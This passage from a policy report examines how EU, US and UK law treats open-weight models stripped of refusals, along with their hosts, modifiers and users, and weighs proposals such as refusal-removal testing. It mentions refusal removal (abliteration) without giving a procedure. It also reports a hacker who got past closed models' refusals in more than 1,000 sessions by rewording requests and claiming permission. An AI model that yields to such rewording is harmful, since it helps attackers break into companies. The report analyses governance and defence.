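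A provider that adopts these measures alone may simply lose its worst customers to a competitor. Routers make switching easier, but a router also handles a customer's requests to every provider it connects, so it is well placed to check identities and spot an account that providers keep banning. If routers, cloud companies and payment companies made basic checks a condition of doing business, a permissive host would find it harder to gain customers by skipping them. People with their own hardware could still avoid these measures, but far fewer people have hardware that can run the largest models.

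## What the law asks of developers, hosts and users

The law can require checks of every company, including those that would not adopt them voluntarily. By December 2026, legislators had put most duties on companies that train very large models and on people and websites that make or spread sexual images without consent. They had said much less about people who remove a model's refusals and companies that sell access to the modified model.

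### Developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training a model with one billion parameters takes roughly that many, and most of the models that people modify are bigger.

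The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the documentation or appoint the representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and the guidelines list such limits as disqualifying. The Apache and MIT licences have no such limit.

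The exemption has little effect on misuse, since the duties it removes are mostly paperwork, but its conditions could matter more. A developer may verify users before they download the weights, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence may also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. But the licence must let people alter the model freely, so a developer that bans removing safeguards, as Llama's terms do, might lose the exemption, though the guidelines don't address such bans directly.

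The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models that are equally capable. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but the Commission won't accept safeguards alone as grounds. This rule suits open-weight models because people who download them can remove the models' refusals.

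The Commission also treats everything a developer builds from the same initial training run as one model. The later training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 would therefore count as a change to an existing model. If that model is above the systemic-risk threshold, Z.ai has to keep reassessing it as it changes.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a model's recall, but recalling an open-weight model would stop only official distribution.

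### Developers in the United States

The US has no comparable federal law. President Trump wrote in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order he signed on June 2, 2026, that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

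In August, officials finished the White House framework for reviewing AI models, but they had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in early August that the framework would leave out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. If the exemption covers only those, reviewing Chinese open-weight models would depend on their developers volunteering them to the US government, which seems unlikely.

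The exemption spares smaller developers a delay and helps American open-weight models compete with Chinese ones. But review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one like Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off when officials objected.

Secret review rules also favor large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that knows what reviewers will look for can plan its tests and release dates accordingly.

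Two states have binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

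New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law exempts open-weight models or requires developers to test how easily someone can remove a model's refusals. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't stop them from publishing a model.

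These state laws may not last. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### People who modify models

Under the EU guidelines, someone who alters another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is:

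10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Removing refusals takes far less. Anthropic spent at most a few thousand dollars on computing to do it to GLM-5.3. Suppose someone spends $5,000, renting processors at $2 an hour, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. These are rough assumptions. The money buys 2,500 hours, or 9 million seconds:

9,000,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^21 operations

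That is about a thousandth of the threshold, which would cost around $4.6 million to reach at the same prices. Abliteration can use much less computing power than this.

Modifiers who don't know how much computing the original model took, and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The $5,000 job would still use only about a ninth of the lower threshold.

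The European Commission deliberately set this threshold high. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers take on these duties only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most people can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. That suits someone who adapts a model to medical note-taking, but the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a model has become. The modification that cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on Tech Against Terrorism's safety test to almost nothing almost certainly took a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original.

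The guidelines may allow a stricter reading. Their test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that computing power isn't the only criterion. The Commission could argue that removing refusals from a very capable model greatly increases its systemic risk, however little computing power it takes. But the FAQ presents the one-third threshold as if it were the whole test. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Orrick adds that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications by the same person over time count together.

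The duties probably wouldn't apply to many hobbyists even on a stricter reading, because the law covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That can include free models but may not include a hobby project. Abliteration.ai is clearly a business, but the EU's duties for model developers don't apply to it if its edit to GLM-5.3 falls below the threshold.

### Hosts and platforms

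The EU guidelines treat whoever uploads a model to a repository as its provider, so a site like Hugging Face doesn't take on a developer's duties by hosting it. Repositories are instead subject to general laws on what users upload.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to act on the reports promptly. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can become liable for it, but the act doesn't allow governments to make hosts monitor everything. These rules help against child abuse images, which are illegal in themselves, but do much less about a language model that doesn't refuse requests, because no EU-wide law makes such a model illegal.

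Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. X is one of them, and the Commission opened an investigation into its use of Grok in January 2026. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, well below the threshold, though the legal count also includes visitors without accounts.

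The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The act covers pictures and videos but not the models that produce them, so someone can use the same model to make another fake after a platform removes the first.

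The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it when they find it. Pornography sites must check visitors' ages. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for not checking ages, not for creating nude images of people.

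The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, did not clearly cover chatbots that talk to one person at a time, unless they also search the web or produce pornography. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap, which matters for permissive hosts because most of their customers use chatbots this way.

### Toolmakers and users

In February 2025, the UK government introduced an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Police who find an image model trained on pictures of a victim could therefore act on the file itself, without proving who made each picture. The offence does not cover an ordinary image model merely because someone could misuse it.

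The government later proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce this material, a power that the Internet Watch Foundation lacked in 2025.

A new EU ban covers child abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who haven't consented. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the ban has applied since December 2, 2026, including to systems already on the market. Fines under this part of the AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

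The ban applies to a company that offers an AI system if the system exists to make such material. It also applies if the company lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make such material without significant technical changes. The second condition would probably have applied to Grok in early January 2026, when users could undress people in photographs by asking.

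These rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the company released the system, with open-source release given as an example. For a downloadable model, that may mean no more than publishing a safer version. It is unclear whether removing a model's safeguards with an automated tool counts as a "significant technical modification", because the weights change significantly but the user may need to do very little.

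The ban also covers AI *systems*, and the European Commission says a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A Hugging Face Space that edits photographs has an interface, but a small file that makes an image model draw a particular woman does not, so the file may fall outside the ban unless someone builds it into an app.

Businesses and other organisations may not use any AI system to make the banned material. But the AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, such as a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate. Criminal law has to cover these cases. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such fakes, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create one of an adult or to ask someone else to do so.

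The law punishes hacking whatever tool the attacker used. Trump's order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing computer-crime laws against people who use AI to get into computers illegally, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). This approach leaves honest security testers free to use a modified model, but prosecutors still have to find the attacker.

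### Foreign developers and anonymous uploaders

The AI Act applies to a Chinese or American developer that offers a model in the EU, even if it has no office there. It can also apply to foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU takes on the duties instead.

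A fine is harder to collect from a developer that only publishes free weights from abroad than from one that sells to European businesses and has revenue to lose. Ofcom faced a similar problem in 2025, when it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court.

If an anonymous uploader breaks the law, the authorities may not know whom to charge. Regulators can usually reach the repository that hosts the modified model, but if the model itself isn't illegal, they have no clear basis for ordering its removal. The law is therefore much easier to enforce against a company with customers and assets in the country than against someone who gives away a modified language model under a false name.

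### Proposals for changing the rules

Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing a model's refusals before they release it, and to publish the results. Hadley also wants duties for the companies that run modified models. Others would restrict or delay the release of the weights of the most capable models. Uren (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the fight to control models can't be won, and would put the effort into protecting likely targets.

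| Proposal | Cost to competition | Cost to research | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of refusal removal | Small developers must pay for skilled testers | Delays before scientists get the weights | Almost none |
| Duties on inference providers | Checks cost small hosts more per customer | Independent security researchers may fail the checks | Hosts collect identities and perhaps conversations |
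| Limits on the most capable open releases | Sellers of closed models face fewer rivals | Outside scientists can't study the strongest weights | Hospitals and law firms can't run the strongest models themselves |
| Defence of likely targets | Small organisations struggle to pay for security | Almost none | More monitoring of networks and staff |

Hadley supports publishing weights in general, but favours a controlled release, or none, if the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable. Existing refusals can nearly always be removed, so most models would fail a removal test. In practice, the decision would depend on the capability level at which failure matters, which regulators would have to set. Publishing the test results would still show buyers and hosts which models need extra protection.

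He also wants inference providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run modified models at scale. This would fill part of the gap left by the EU's one-third rule, because hosts would have duties no matter how little computing the modification took. It would not affect a small model run on a laptop. The rule would also need to define "at scale" carefully, or a novelist with a heavy workload might have to justify writing crime fiction to the provider.

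Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services governments can influence, for example by requiring customer checks. The case for limiting open releases is that publishing a powerful model's weights removes that point of control. Clark also describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator. Developers would share models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later perhaps by law. For open-weight models, this would give reviewers a last chance to object. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which, like Google DeepMind, sells closed models that compete with open ones.

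Any limit should depend on a model's tested ability rather than training compute alone, because later training can make a model much more dangerous while adding little compute. It would also need foreign cooperation, since people who modify models could switch to Chinese ones if American developers stopped publishing theirs. A limit in one country might still delay the spread of a capability by months, but only while that country's developers were ahead.

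Uren's main evidence is the case of a low-skilled hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in total across more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and stressed that he had permission. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without information about the user's intent, and that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a computer at their desk.

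The case shows how weak those safeguards were, but it doesn't show that stronger ones would fail. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, block exploit writing even when a user claims permission. Protecting targets also works much better against hacking than against other harms, because a company can install a patch, but a schoolgirl can't alter her photographs in a way that would reliably stop a model from making fake nude images of her.

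Uren is more optimistic about police action against criminal services. In the same newsletter, he notes that the operators of Bumblebee, a program for delivering malware, were back within five months of a police operation in May 2024. He compares such operations to mowing a lawn, and still thinks they are worthwhile because criminals lose time rebuilding and trust one another less. The same argument supports closing permissive hosts that knowingly serve criminals, even if new ones keep appearing.
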